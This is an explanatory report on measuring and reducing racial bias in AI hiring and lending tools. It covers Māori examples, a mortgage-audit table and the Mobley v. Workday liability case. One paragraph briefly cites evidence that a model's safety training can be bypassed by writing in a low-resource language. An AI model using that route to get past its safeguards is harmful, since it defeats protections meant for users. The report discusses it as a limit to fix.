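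A test can understate discrimination when the model often fails to recognise an applicant's race. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 10 percentage points whenever it recognises that she is Native American. If it recognises 48% of the test applications, the measured gap is 4.8 points. A real applicant who lists a tribal college and a job with a tribal government would probably face the full 10. Surnames are an especially poor cue for Native Americans, as with BISG.

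Yogarajan, Dobbie and Gouk (2023), in *Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, give an example of a stereotype about Māori. They asked GPT-2, an early language model, to continue two phrases. It continued "Two brown Māori men" with an arrest for disorderly conduct and driving without insurance, and "Two white kiwi men" with a description of people who were good at hunting and helped their community. The first continuation was also wrong about New Zealand law, since driving without insurance is not an offence there. One pair of examples from an early model cannot show how often a model produces such stereotypes, but it shows the kind of association a test should look for.

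Many standard bias tests use fixed lists of words, so they would miss bias against groups that aren't on the lists. The Sentence Encoder Association Test, for example, puts names or group labels into simple sentences such as "Jeremiah is a person", then measures whether the model's internal representation of one group is closer to a stereotype than its representation of another. The usual lists contrast Black and white Americans, so a model could get a perfect result and still associate Māori with crime.

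Some corrections have the same limit. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences with certain words swapped, so that a sentence about a Black man also appears with a white man. If the list of swaps contains only "black" and "white", a sentence about a Māori man gets no such copy. Yogarajan and colleagues propose adding Māori names such as Nikau and contrasting "Māori" with "Pākehā", a term mostly used for white New Zealanders. Local lists also need care, since another of their suggested pairs contrasts "Māori" with "kiwi", even though Māori are kiwis too. The paper gives examples but does not measure how much the new lists would help.

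The problem is harder to fix in languages with little training text. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that where developers have described their training data, it is often at least 90% English. It also cites evidence that people can get around a model's safety training by writing in a language with little training text. A correction that works in English may therefore fail in te reo Māori, or in New Zealand English that mixes in Māori words. Developers could collect more text, but Indigenous data sovereignty would give Māori a say in whether and how developers used it. Māori could also choose the cues for a paired test, such as an iwi affiliation or attendance at a Māori-language school.

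### Changing the text or training further

Only a model's developer can address the source of an association by removing hostile text from the training data or adding examples that contradict a stereotype. Text that isn't hostile can also cause bias. Thousands of accurate reports about poverty in minority neighbourhoods, for example, could lead a model to treat an address as a sign of risk. Swapping words in the training data does little about dialect, which involves grammar as well as vocabulary.

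Further training on people's ratings is cheaper than retraining a model from scratch. The hiring results could mean that this training reduces bias against Black applicants, but they could also mean that it creates a preference for them. Biderman and colleagues argue that such fixes often change a model's output but leave the underlying bias in place. They give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied without changing what the model had learned.

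### Instructions and hidden cues

An employer or lender that buys access to a model can usually change only the prompt. The instruction that worked for Bowen and colleagues did not work reliably in the later mortgage audit. The table shows how much higher each model's denial rate was for applications from minority areas, in percentage points, averaged over five states and three groups.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as a fair-lending examiner |
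|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama for finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A general instruction to be fair and obey lending law increased Qwen's gap to 6.8 points and made its reasons for refusal vaguer. For Black areas in Illinois, the model gave "Other" in 68% of refusals, compared with 42% for the matched white areas. US lending rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and an applicant cannot correct or dispute a reason listed only as "Other".

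Removing the cue is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it. The two versions of each mortgage application differed only in two facts about the neighbourhood, and the researchers had set the models to give identical answers to identical prompts, so deleting those facts would have eliminated the gap. A lender can also remove names and addresses before giving the model an application. Dialect, universities and work histories can suggest someone's race too, but they are harder to remove without losing useful information.

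### Testing before deployment

An employer should test the complete system with its own prompt and format and with typical applications, because a result for one set-up may not apply to another. Vohra and Ravikiran also recommend adding a known bias to see whether the test detects it. For example, a tester could lower one group's rankings by half a place and check that the measured gap is about half a place.

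The test must also include enough pairs. If a model gives different decisions for about 6% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, a test with 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss most of the gaps in the hiring table. With 24,024 pairs, the margin is about 0.3 points.

After deployment, the employer can compare selection rates by group to look for disparate impact, and later compare the performance of the people it hired. Selective labels limit the second comparison, because the employer can't observe how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

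### Mobley v. Workday

Many employers buy screening software instead of building it, which raises the question of who is liable if it discriminates. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on this question. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications, and its customers include many of the largest US banks, according to Crosman (2026) in *The risks of the Workday AI lawsuit for banks*.

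Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability, partly because they rely on biased training data.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that employment discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent" of that employer. If employers let Workday's software reject candidates or move them forward, they have delegated a traditional part of hiring, and Workday can be liable as their agent. The federal agency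 that enforces employment discrimination law had also taken this position, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

Judge Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that did not know about the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agent liability no one could be. But an employer does not escape responsibility by delegating hiring, and the vendor and employer can both be liable for the same decision. Lin had to assume at this stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

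Her reasoning depends on what the software does, so it applies whether or not the software uses a language model. A company that only licenses a general model to a screening vendor might have a stronger defence, because employers have not directly delegated any of their hiring to that company.

In June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law to continue (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). Black applicants then asked to sue as a class (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed the proposed classes on November 10 (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The dispute covers three features that compare CVs with job postings, measure how well applications match a job, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies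 built them, that each customer chooses whether to use them, and that recruiters make the decisions.

Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Suppose employers without a feature reject 90% of both Black and white applicants, while employers with it reject 95% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. Rejected applicants would describe the same experience at both groups of employers, even though the feature halved Black applicants' chance of success. A useful comparison would be of rejection rates by race, adjusted for differences between the jobs and applicants.

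Workday has also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age discrimination claims, saying there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she rejects the proposed classes, applicants may have to prove individually that a feature scored them and contributed to their rejection, using records that Workday and the employers hold.
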